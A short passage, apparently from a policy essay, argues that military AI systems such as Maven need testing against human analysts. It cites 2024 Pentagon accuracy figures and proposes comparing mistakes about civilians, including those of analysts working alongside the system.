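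The British argument also needs evidence that a particular system does better than the people it would assist or replace. In the 2024 Pentagon data, human analysts identified objects correctly 84% of the time, compared with 60% for Maven. The Brennan Center, an American policy institute, says that many claims about the effectiveness of military AI remain untested. An armed force could test them by giving analysts and the system the same cases with known answers, then comparing their mistakes about each group of civilians. It should also test analysts working with the system, because they may do better than either alone or may accept its errors.
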